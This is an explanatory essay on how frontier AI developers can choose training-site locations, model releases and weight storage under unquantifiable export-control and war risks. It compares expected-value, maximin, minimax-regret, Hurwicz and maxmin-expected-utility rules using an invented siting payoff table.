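# How AI developers should decide under unquantifiable regulatory and geopolitical uncertainty

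## The choices developers face and what deep uncertainty means

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They sign contracts for buildings, power and chips long before they can use them, and in the meantime governments keep changing the rules under which they may build and sell. The most important of these rules are export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to them. Wars also matter because an enemy can attack data centres, as the strikes in the Gulf have shown.

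AI developers have to make decisions even though nobody can attach well-founded odds to the next change in the rules or the next war. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have argued for about a century over how to do that, and most of their advice falls into four groups. Some recommend estimating the odds anyway and choosing whatever does best on average. Others recommend guarding against the worst outcome, looking for a plan that does tolerably well across many possible futures, or delaying irreversible steps.

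### Three choices and how long they bind

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and buildings and power to run them, so choosing where to train means signing long contracts for particular sites. Anthropic disclosed many of its own terms in October 2026, in a prospectus for a stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, from the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), compares them. Some of the power and data centre arrangements run for 20 years, and Anthropic owes certain payments under them whether or not it uses the capacity. Its chip leases run for five years. It orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and commits to buildings before chips.

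Some deals are much easier to leave. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes two very different contracts. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. Leaving therefore costs Anthropic roughly three more months of rent, or $3.75 billion, but Anthropic also risks SpaceX cancelling. By contrast, a lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus lasts twenty years. Most of Anthropic's obligations are long-term. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total at $900.9 billion by November 2026, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months.

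An act is irreversible when undoing it is impossible or very costly. A twenty-year site contract is close to irreversible by that standard, because the developer may still owe the rent if a new rule stops chips from reaching the country or a war shuts the site.

Releasing a model binds the developer far less than signing a lease. The developer chooses which countries and customers get access and when, and can start with a few vetted users before widening access in steps. It can also withdraw the model as long as the model runs on servers it controls. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic did this for all users in June 2026 when the US Commerce Department ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to two models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company owes for computing years ahead, while its customers can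 leave at any time. Delaying a release is expensive in a different way from signing a lease, because the computing bill continues while the new model earns nothing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put Anthropic's computing bill at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

After releasing a model, a developer cannot take back what users have already obtained from it, such as code or instructions for doing something dangerous. If the developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies either.

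The remaining choice is where to keep the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that wants to serve customers from data centres on several continents will usually need copies there, and each copy is another place from which a thief or a government might take the weights. The developer can place or delete a copy quickly, so decisions about storage are much easier to reverse than decisions about buildings, but it cannot undo a theft. The law also treats weights as a separate problem. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* distinguishes control of the weights from control of the answers users get from a model, and a government could restrict either one without the other.

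### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished two things that everyday speech calls "risk". He kept the word for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. He called the rest "uncertainty", which he thought usually arises because a situation is too nearly unique to be grouped with others. An insurer of ten thousand houses cannot tell which will burn, but it knows roughly how many will and can treat the losses as a regular cost. A developer that signs for one large foreign site in a decade has too few deals to predict or spread its losses this way.

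In *The General Theory of Employment*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was only slightly so, and the weather was moderately so. His examples of the most uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for a calculable probability about such matters: "We simply do not know." All of them bear on a data centre with a twenty-year contract.

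Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people cannot always say which of two probabilities is greater. He thought insurers' willingness to quote odds on almost anything, including elections, was weak evidence that a number always exists. An underwriter needs only a premium that exceeds the likely loss, and can set one without knowing the probability.

Knight and Keynes both saw a difficulty with distinguishing measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty, and it remains unresolved. Knight wrote that the distinction makes no difference to how a person acts when facing a single decision. The person turns an opinion into a fraction, a number of successes in a number of trials, and feels the same about it as about any other probability. Knight doubted that many decisions are isolated in this way, because gains and losses over a lifetime partly cancel out,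 but he made an exception for a decision that puts a person's whole fortune at stake. Large site contracts come closer to that exception than most business decisions do. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of obligations and had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Keynes observed that because people have to act, they behave as if they had a proper calculation behind them, a habit he accused classical economics of sharing. Neither observation settles whether a developer *ought* to treat its own guess as a probability, and defenders of probability-weighing have their own arguments for doing so.

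Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel defined "deep uncertainty" in a 2013 encyclopedia of operations research, and *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) quotes their definition. It covers two situations. In the milder one, people can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by how likely they seem. In the more severe one, "what is known is only that we do not know". A developer that has no numerical probabilities but is confident that tighter rules at home are likelier than a war abroad can rank those futures, so to that extent its uncertainty is not deep.

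Other definitions of deep uncertainty are looser. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, includes cases where people lack full information about, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the actions open to them, the results of those actions or the value of the results. Disagreement belongs in the definition because a company decides through many people. A finance chief and a policy chief may each hold firm odds on a new export rule, but this doesn't help the company if their odds conflict.

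Definitions of deep uncertainty share the idea that people can list plausible scenarios but cannot know, or agree on, how likely each is. A scenario here is one possible course of rules and geopolitical events, with no probability attached unless someone states one. Planners have applied methods built for such situations mainly to problems like climate adaptation and water supply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the suitability of these methods for frontier AI remains largely untested.

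### Why rules and wars resist frequencies

Some data centre problems, such as chip failures and construction overruns, are risks in Knight's sense, because past records show how often they happen and a developer can budget for them. Export rules and wars are harder to budget for, first because there are so few cases to count. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the June 2026 order to Anthropic as the first time that export controls had been enforced to control access to an AI model. Until then, export controls had affected AI almost entirely through chips. The one earlier attempt to cover weights, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, was dropped after the change of president. One abandoned rule and one order are too few to estimate how often such controls will be imposed.

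An analyst can widen the reference class to count all controls on technology exports, or all wars in countries that host data centres. But the resulting number depends on where the analyst draws the boundary, and the analyst cannot tell from the record which boundary is right for a kind of rule that has existed for a few months.

The changes also come in jumps. Rules can stay the same for a year and then change within days, whereas a price usually moves in small steps, so last month's value is a fair guide to this month's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public comment period. After the Diffusion Rule fell, the Trump administration promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*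 left its form and timing open, and described both a stricter worldwide licensing system and a narrow set of controls aimed at smuggling hotspots as possible.

In November 2026 BIS filed a rule that took effect three days later. Among other things, it required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded qualifying users headquartered in the United States. An American developer with a site in Malaysia could therefore keep its supply of chips, subject to some reporting by the exporter, while a rival based elsewhere needed a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), observers had generally anticipated some of the changes but not others, so even specialists did not foresee the whole rule.

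Export policy is also hard to forecast because few people decide it. Knight noticed that a producer can forecast the wants of many customers better than one customer can forecast their own, because individual whims cancel out in a crowd, but a handful of officials is too few for that. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the November rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, so a developer that had studied only BIS would have missed the offices behind the rule. In June, Axios listed the officials who were running AI policy "for now". Two architects of the administration's AI agenda were leaving or doing less, with David Sacks stepping back from daily work and Sriram Krishnan preparing to leave. One resignation or quarrel can matter a good deal in a group that small. Anthropic evidently agrees, since its prospectus lists the government's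 attitude towards the company among the things that could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Decisions to go to war share these features. They are rare, they arrive suddenly and a few leaders make them.

### The siting example

Decision theorists usually begin with a table. Each row is an act the decider could take, each column is a way the world could turn out, and each cell holds the result. Helgeson stresses that drawing up the table is a separate task that comes before any choice, and that decision theorists have given it comparatively little attention. The table below is for a developer that must place its next training site either in its home country or abroad. It shows invented payoffs, meaning what each option yields to the developer in each scenario, in billions of dollars.

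| Option | Open rules | Home limits | Foreign cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at home | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Build abroad | 10 | 9 | −8 |
| Split between the two | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| Wait a year, then build in the better place | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Under open rules the developer may build where it likes, and the example supposes that the foreign site is more profitable, say because power is cheaper there. Under home limits the authorities restrict building at home, so a home site earns very little. In the foreign cut-off, export controls or a war close the foreign site. A developer that built there loses 8, because it has spent money on a site it cannot use and still owes rent.

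Splitting puts half the project in each place, so its payoffs lie midway between those of the two single sites: 8 under open rules (between 6 and 10), 5 under home limits (between 1 and 9) and −1 in the cut-off (between 6 and −8). For waiting, the example assumes that after a year the developer can see which scenario has come about and builds in the better place for it. It then receives the best payoff for that scenario minus a delay penalty of 4, which stands for lost sales and rivals' gains. That gives 10 − 4 = 6 under open rules, 9 − 4 = 5 under home limits and 6 − 4 = 2 in the cut-off.

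No option is best in every scenario. Building abroad has the highest payoff under open rules and under home limits, but the lowest in the cut-off, where building at home is best. The developer also can't rule out any option by comparing it with another, because no option does at least as well as another in all three scenarios. Waiting, for example, matches splitting under home limits and beats it in the cut-off, but its payoff is 2 lower under open rules. Splitting and waiting are not the best choice in any scenario, so they can appeal only to a developer that doesn't know which scenario will occur.

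The loss of 8 depends on the decision to build abroad being hard to reverse. If the developer could leave the foreign site on ninety days' notice, as Anthropic can with its SpaceX capacity, the loss from a cut-off would be much smaller, and the case for building abroad would be stronger in every column where it is now in doubt.

A real developer would be unsure of the payoffs as well as the scenarios, and might find options that the table doesn't list. The table also has only three scenarios, so "foreign cut-off" has to cover both a licence dispute that ends after some months and a missile strike. These would do quite different amounts of damage, but the table gives both a payoff of −8. Helgeson describes this as a trade-off. Fewer, broader scenarios make likelihoods easier to judge, but the results within each scenario are more mixed and harder to value. The payoffs also count only the developer's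 own money. They leave out harm that a model might do to other people, although where and how fast a developer builds may affect that harm.

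## The case for weighing scenarios by probability

The most familiar way to choose from a table like the one for the training site is to give each scenario a probability, multiply each payoff by the probability of its scenario, and add up the results for each option. The sum is the option's expected value, or average payoff, and the developer picks the option with the highest one. Defenders of this method accept that under deep uncertainty the probabilities will be guesses. But they argue that the developer has to act anyway, and that any action will make sense on some guesses and not on others, whether or not the developer writes them down.

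### The siting example with odds

Let q be the probability of a foreign cut-off, and suppose the developer splits the remaining probability between open rules and home limits in a ratio of 5 to 3. If q is 20%, open rules have a probability of 50% and home limits 30%. Building abroad is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × (−8) = 6.1 billion dollars on average. The table shows the same calculation for every option at three values of q.

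| Option | q = 20% | q = 28.2% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at home | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Build abroad | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Split between the two | 5.3 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Wait a year | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Building abroad has the highest expected value if the probability of a cut-off, q, is 20%, and building at home does if it is 40%. Compared with building at home, building abroad has a payoff 4 higher under open rules and 8 higher under home limits, an average advantage of 5.5 when those scenarios are weighted 5 to 3. In a cut-off, its payoff is 14 lower. Building abroad is therefore better than building at home when 5.5 × (1 − q) is greater than 14q, or when q is below about 28%. Splitting always has an expected value midway between the two single sites, so it is never the sole best option. Waiting comes close at the switching point but never leads at these odds.

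The 5 to 3 ratio is itself a guess, but changing it can only move the switching point between 22% and 36%. It is 22% if the developer is sure that rules will stay open unless a cut-off comes, and 36% if it is sure of home limits instead. A developer that puts the chance of a cut-off below 22% should therefore build abroad whatever it thinks about the other two scenarios.

A wrong guess near the switching point also costs little on average. If a developer guesses 25% and builds abroad when a better-informed forecaster would have said 33%, it gives up about 0.9 billion by the forecaster's odds. If it guesses 20% when the forecaster would have said 40%, it gives up 2.3 billion.

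Averaging still gives weight to unlikely disasters. *A Small Chance of Disaster* (Broome, 2013) gives the example of a house fire, which is unlikely but so bad that it may still justify buying an extinguisher. If a cut-off cost the developer 30 billion instead of 8, building abroad would drop from first place to last at q = 20%, with an expected value of 1.7. Broome also distinguishes an older version of the theory, which averages how good each result would be, from a modern one, which averages "utility", a scale that can differ from goodness to allow for dislike of risk. A developer that would go bankrupt if it lost 8 billion could use such a scale to give that loss extra weight.

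### Why consistent choices imply probabilities

The best-known argument for averaging comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) began with a person's preferences among acts, without assuming any probabilities, and proposed axioms that he thought a consistent person would want those preferences to meet.

The person must be able to compare any two acts, and the preferences must not run in a circle. When Savage found that he preferred one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs. He had no difficulty reversing one of the preferences.

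Another axiom comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. Formally, if two acts have the same result in some scenario, that result should not affect the choice between them. For example, building at home and waiting both have a payoff of 6 under open rules. A developer that prefers waiting should still prefer it if that shared payoff were 0 or 20 instead.

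Savage added that learning which event has happened should not reverse a preference between final results. He also held that someone betting on one of two events should pick the same event whether the prize is a penny or a dollar. The remaining axioms require the person to prefer some results to others and add a technical condition that lets a ranking of events by likelihood be turned into numerical probabilities.

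Savage proved that anyone who follows these axioms acts as if they had given every event a probability and every result a value, and always chose the act with the highest probability-weighted average value. The siting table shows how a choice can reveal a judgment about probability. Waiting pays 4 billion more than building at home under home limits, 4 billion less in a cut-off, and the same under open rules. A developer that prefers waiting to building at home, and values each billion equally, is therefore treating home limits as more likely than a cut-off, even if its executives insist that nobody can estimate either. Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat the chance of Donald Trump's re-election in the same way as the chance of heads in a fair coin toss. Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty then makes no difference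 to how a person should choose.

Savage's proof is about consistency, and people can be consistent and badly wrong. One developer can put the probability of a cut-off at 5% and another at 60%, and both can satisfy every axiom. Savage wanted the axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the probabilities in the proof need not match what the person believes. Savage also thought that people could apply the theory only to "small worlds", simplified problems that leave most of life out, and he could not give general rules for choosing them. The siting table is a small world with three scenarios, and the axioms don't help a developer decide whether those are the right three.

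The sure-thing principle also requires that the act not change the probability of the event, a condition that matters to developers. Pearl (2016) sets this condition in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retelling an example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In it, the election is for mayor and the businessman believes that buying the property would help the Democrat win. If he also thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, buying could be a good deal after the election, whoever wins, but a terrible one before it.

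Governments may well react to where a developer builds. Suppose the chance of a cut-off is 20% if the developer builds at home but 30% if it builds abroad, because a large foreign site draws the attention of export officials. Building abroad is then worth 4.3 and building at home 4.5, so building at home is the better choice. The developer can still average over the scenarios, but it has to estimate separate probabilities for each option.

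### Getting odds from people and combining them

Savage distrusted asking people how probable something is, because their answer may have nothing to do with how they would act. He imagined offering someone a choice between a brown egg and a white egg, with a dollar as the prize if the egg they chose was good. If they choose the brown egg, they think it is more likely to be good. Savage thought that people making their own decisions need only ask themselves what they would do if offered such a bet.

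Analysts can put numbers on such comparisons by using a lottery with known odds. They might ask an executive to choose between a prize if the foreign site is cut off and the same prize if the executive draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 28 of them red. An executive who prefers the bag thinks a cut-off has less than a 28% chance, and in the siting example that is almost all the developer needs to know.

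A developer must then combine several people's answers, and the method it uses can decide the outcome. Suppose the finance chief says 15% and the policy chief says 45%. The ordinary average is 30%, so the developer should build at home. Some forecasters instead convert the probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, which for two odds is the square root of their product. This gives about 27.5%, so the developer should build abroad. The expected values of the two sites differ by at most 0.4 billion at either figure, but if a cut-off comes, the choice of site makes a difference of 14 billion.

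### Are the odds made up?

Critics object that the calculation relies on best-guess odds more than the evidence for them justifies. Broome's answer, quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, is to keep expected utility theory and "do your best with probabilities and values". He concedes that there are genuine reasons to doubt the theory, but thinks it "nearer to the truth than the alternatives".

The worry behind the objection, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, is that the best plan under someone's best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose the developer's best guess for the chance of a cut-off is 20%, but it can't exclude anything from 10% to 50%. Building abroad has an expected value of 7.9 if the chance is 10%. If the chance is 50%, its expected value is only 0.8, compared with 5.1 for building at home.

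One reply, which Mogensen and Thorstad trace to Savage, is that a developer unsure of the right probability can still arrive at a single one. If it finds 10%, 20% and 50% equally plausible, it can average them to get about 27%. In the siting example, expected values change linearly with q, so the developer should act just as if it had started with 27%.

The philosopher James Joyce rejects the assumption that there is one right figure to be unsure about. He argues that data are often incomplete or ambiguous, and that opinions should then be "similarly incomplete, imprecise or equivocal". On this view, a careful developer's opinion about a cut-off might simply be "between 10% and 50%". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a range to a committee whose members each hold an exact probability. Joyce need not accept that the developer should average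 these probabilities, because he does not treat them as competing guesses at one correct figure.

A developer with a range of probabilities may also be undecided between two sites without thinking them equally good. If it thought them equal, a small rent reduction at one would be enough to make it choose that site, but the same reduction may not be enough if it is undecided. Savage considered letting some acts be incomparable in this way, and guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley".

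Some experiments suggest that many people treat vague odds differently from known ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No exact probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. The choices also break Savage's axiom, since drawing a yellow marble pays the same for both bets in each pair. The Encyclopedia notes that in some experiments the pattern was less common than researchers usually assume.

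### Elga's argument for sharp probabilities

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would have exact probabilities, because no good rule tells people how to act on a range. He concedes that imprecise opinions look natural. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, it seems silly to put an exact probability on the next object being toothpaste, but Elga holds that a perfectly rational person would still have one.

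His argument uses two bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. A person is offered the bets one after the other, knows this in advance, and learns nothing about the weather in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is irrational.

Anyone with an exact probability avoids the mistake of refusing both bets, because Bet A is attractive whenever the chance of rain is below 60% and Bet B whenever it is above 40%. If the person's opinion is "between 10% and 80%", each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. The natural rule for such cases allows the person to accept or refuse each bet, so they may refuse both. A developer could make a similar mistake by rejecting a foreign site because a cut-off might be likely, then rejecting cheap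 insurance against it because a cut-off might be unlikely, when the two together would have guaranteed a profit.

Elga considers several ways to repair the range view:

- **Use the midpoint.** The person bets as if the probability were 45%. But someone who thought the evidence too thin for an exact probability has no reason to accept exact betting odds.
- **Narrow the range after each choice.** Refusing Bet A would shrink the range to 60–80%, and the person would then accept Bet B. Elga objects that people would be changing their minds about the weather without learning anything about it.
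- **Judge the choices together.** The person might plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A, or regard the two refusals as irrational only in combination. Elga replies that a person who cares only about money faces the same payoffs from Bet B whatever happened earlier, so the earlier refusal can't matter.

Philosophers dispute the last reply in particular. Some hold that a rational person should stick to a good plan even when breaking it would leave them no worse off at the time. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) goes further and treats such sequences as evidence for imprecise probabilities.

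Planning is a better answer for companies than for Elga's imaginary bettor, since boards adopt strategies partly so that later decisions will fit earlier ones. A developer that uses a range of probabilities could check its contracts, insurance and hedges together. It would still need a rule for cases where the range straddles 28%, such as maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by its lowest expected value within the range. A developer that uses one figure throughout needs neither the check nor the extra rule. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't make the figure better founded.

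### Can anyone forecast rules and wars?

Best-guess odds would be easier to defend if forecasters had a good record on similar events. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI bots in tournaments now called FutureEval. According to Metaculus, the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, on a scale where 0 means equal accuracy. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) adds that the professionals had won every comparison up to then.

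These results don't show that either group is accurate about export rules, because the scores only compare the two groups with each other. The questions also concern the near future. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus (2026) scored 297 questions that resolved between January and May, while some of Anthropic's data centre contracts run for twenty years.

Another benchmark, ForecastBench, includes questions for which a prediction market already has a price. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of its 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. Where a market exists, a developer will probably do best to copy its price. But a developer will rarely find a market price for the chance that BIS will send it an "is informed" letter.

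Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities for political events from experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems side by side, and tracks which events have happened. It gives median expert forecasts for only six main events, too few to test whether the experts are calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

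Forecasters do not seem to have published dated odds before the AI rule changes of 2025 and 2026. The law firm Jenner & Block described two quite different replacements for the Diffusion Rule as possible, but nobody can score a prediction that leaves both open. Morrison Foerster's remark that observers had anticipated some of the November 2026 changes is weak evidence that such rules are partly predictable.

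A convincing record would consist of many dated, numerical forecasts of export rules, licensing decisions and conflicts. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as always predicting no change, and well calibrated between about 20% and 40%, the range in which the siting decision flips. If a forecaster gave 40 independent events a 20% chance each, the outcomes would be enough to tell whether such events happen 20% or 40% of the time, with less than a 10% chance of error either way. AI export controls alone won't provide 40 independent cases soon, so the record would have to include other technology controls and sanctions, and someone would have to judge whether these are similar enough to combine.

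A forecasting record would test exact probabilities better than ranges. Forecasting contests rely on "strictly proper" scoring rules, under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they believe. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities, such as ranges. Forecasts about long contracts are even harder to test, since nobody can fully check a twenty-year forecast made in 2026 until 2046. A developer would have to rely on questions that resolve within a year or two, and assume that forecasters who do well on those also do well over longer periods.

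## The case for guarding against the worst outcome

A developer without trustworthy odds can compare options by how badly each could turn out. The idea comes from game theory, where a player in a two-sided contest does well to expect the opponent's most damaging move. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald extended it to choices where the uncertainty is about the world rather than an opponent. Other rules soon followed, and *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared the axioms behind them. The rules differ mainly in how much weight they give to good outcomes and to rough ideas about likelihood.

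### Maximin and minimax regret

Wald's maximin rule picks the option a whose lowest payoff u(a, s), over all scenarios s, is highest. In the siting example the lowest payoffs are 1 for building at home, −8 for building abroad, −1 for splitting and 2 for waiting, so the developer waits. Statisticians often call the rule "minimax" because Wald wrote about losses instead of payoffs, but it leads to the same choice. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes Wald's limited defence of the rule, which he thought generally reasonable when prior probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

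Maximin doesn't account for what the developer misses by being careful. Savage proposed a variant that does, minimax regret, in 1951, before he published his axioms for expected utility. Sinn (1980) also credits the economist Jürg Niehans, who published it in 1948. Minimax regret picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff in a scenario and the best payoff available in that scenario: r(a, s) = max u(b, s) − u(a, s), where the maximum is over all the options b.

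| Option | Open rules | Home limits | Foreign cut-off | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build at home | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Build abroad | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Split between the two | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait a year | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The developer also waits under minimax regret. Its regret from waiting is 4 in every scenario because the example sets the loss from delay at 4. The developer would switch to building at home under maximin if that loss exceeded 5, and to splitting under minimax regret if it exceeded 7.

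TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend minimax regret to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and say that RAND's policy analysts used it often. Company executives are in a similar position. If they wait, nobody can later show that another site would have earned over 4 billion more. This gives executives a good reason to like the rule, but shareholders may care more about the money than about how easily executives can defend the decision.

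### Hurwicz's optimism weight

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed judging each option by its best outcome as well as its worst. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he described this approach in 1951 in notes for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. The decider chooses an optimism weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff). When α = 0, only the worst payoff counts, so the rule is the same as maximin.

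In the siting example, waiting scores 2 + 4α, splitting scores −1 + 9α, and building abroad scores −8 + 18α. Waiting is best if α is below 0.6, splitting from 0.6 to about 0.78, and building abroad above that. Building at home scores 1 + 5α, which is never higher than the score for waiting.

It is hard to say why 0.7 would be a better value for α than 0.5. A developer can revise its probability of a cut-off when it learns something about export policy, but that news gives it no reason to change α, which describes its own temperament. The Hurwicz score also leaves out every payoff between the best and the worst, so building abroad would score the same if its payoff under home limits were 0 instead of 9.

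### Why people prefer known odds

Sensible people don't always act as though they had probabilities, which makes maximin and related rules harder to dismiss. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices in which many of them don't. One example has two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn has exactly 50 of each, and the player isn't told the mix in the other. The player wins $100 for drawing the right colour and nothing otherwise.

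Most people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on, but they preferred the 50–50 urn whether they were betting on red or on black. No probabilities fit both preferences, because together they imply that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

Ellsberg put these questions to colleagues and gave them time to reconsider, to see whether they would stand by their answers. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others broke them cheerfully, and Savage himself was among those who still wanted to break them after reflection. These tests were informal, and later experiments gave mixed results, but Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, still call the pattern ubiquitous in the real world.

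The choices don't support maximin either. Every bet has a worst payoff of $0 and a best payoff of $100, so a strict follower of maximin or of Hurwicz's rule would not care which urn to use. Minimax regret doesn't explain the choices either. Ellsberg found that many people would still choose the known urn if it held 49 balls of their colour and 51 of the other, but would switch if its odds got bad enough. They seem to be using rough information about likelihood and giving up a little to know the odds.

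Ellsberg called the quality that bothers people "ambiguity". It depends on how much information they have and how reliable and consistent it is. Ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of information, if the evidence or the experts conflict. A developer faces this kind of ambiguity when its finance and policy chiefs disagree about the chance of a cut-off.

### The lowest average over a range of odds

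In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this behaviour into a general rule called maxmin expected utility. The decider considers a set C of probability distributions that seem possible, instead of just one. The score of each option a is its lowest expected value under any distribution P in C, or min Σ P(s) × u(a, s), and the decider picks the option with the highest score. If someone thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour scores $30, compared with $50 for the known urn.

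Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, began with axioms about preferences. They kept several of the usual axioms, such as a complete ranking of the options, but weakened the one that corresponds to the sure-thing principle. In the standard version, mixing each of two options with the same third option never changes which of the two is better. They require this only when the third option has a guaranteed result, because an uncertain one might hedge one of the two options but not the other.

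They then added an axiom of "uncertainty aversion", under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in the unknown urn removes the uncertainty about the odds, because the chance of winning is then exactly 50% whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when they fit the rule for some set C. Like Savage's proof, theirs concerns consistency and doesn't show that the set is sensible.

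The next table applies the rule to a developer that thinks the chance of a foreign cut-off is between 10% and 50%. As before, open rules and home limits are assumed to split the remaining probability 5 to 3.

| Option | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 50% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at home | 4.31 | 5.06 | 4.31 |
| Build abroad | 7.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Split between the two | 6.09 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
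| Wait a year | 5.26 | 3.81 | 3.81 |

The developer builds at home, although maximin and minimax regret both favour waiting. Building at home does badly only under home limits, which have at most a 34% chance if the 5 to 3 ratio is fixed. If the developer is also unsure of the ratio, and can't rule out that home limits will come whenever a cut-off doesn't, the lowest expected value of building at home falls to 1.5, and waiting becomes the better choice at 3.5.

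The width of the range also matters. A range from 10% to 25% favours building abroad, one from 10% to 33% favours waiting, and one from 10% to 50% favours building at home. A developer that adopts this rule therefore has to decide which odds it can exclude instead of estimating the odds themselves. That is often easier, but the decision still determines where the site goes.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that maxmin expected utility gives too much weight to the most extreme probabilities. They imagine two tax policies that do about equally well if markets work as textbooks describe, and about equally badly if markets fail severely. One does much better in between, but the rule could favour the other because of a slight advantage at the extreme. They raise this objection while examining robust satisficing, the approach of choosing options with acceptable results across most of the plausible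 odds.

The rule is also vulnerable to Elga's trap. If the probability of rain could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, his two bets have lowest expected payoffs of −$5 and −$7.50. A person following the rule therefore refuses each bet when they are offered separately but accepts both when they are offered together.

### Mixing a best guess with the worst case

Ellsberg's own rule is less extreme. The decision-maker makes a best estimate of the odds and scores each option as ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value in the range), where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures confidence in the estimate. Suppose the developer's best estimate of the chance of a cut-off is 20% and the range is still 10% to 50%. Under this rule, the developer builds at home if ρ is below about 0.56, waits if it is between 0.56 and 0.69, splits if it is between 0.69 and about 0.73, and builds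 abroad if it is higher.

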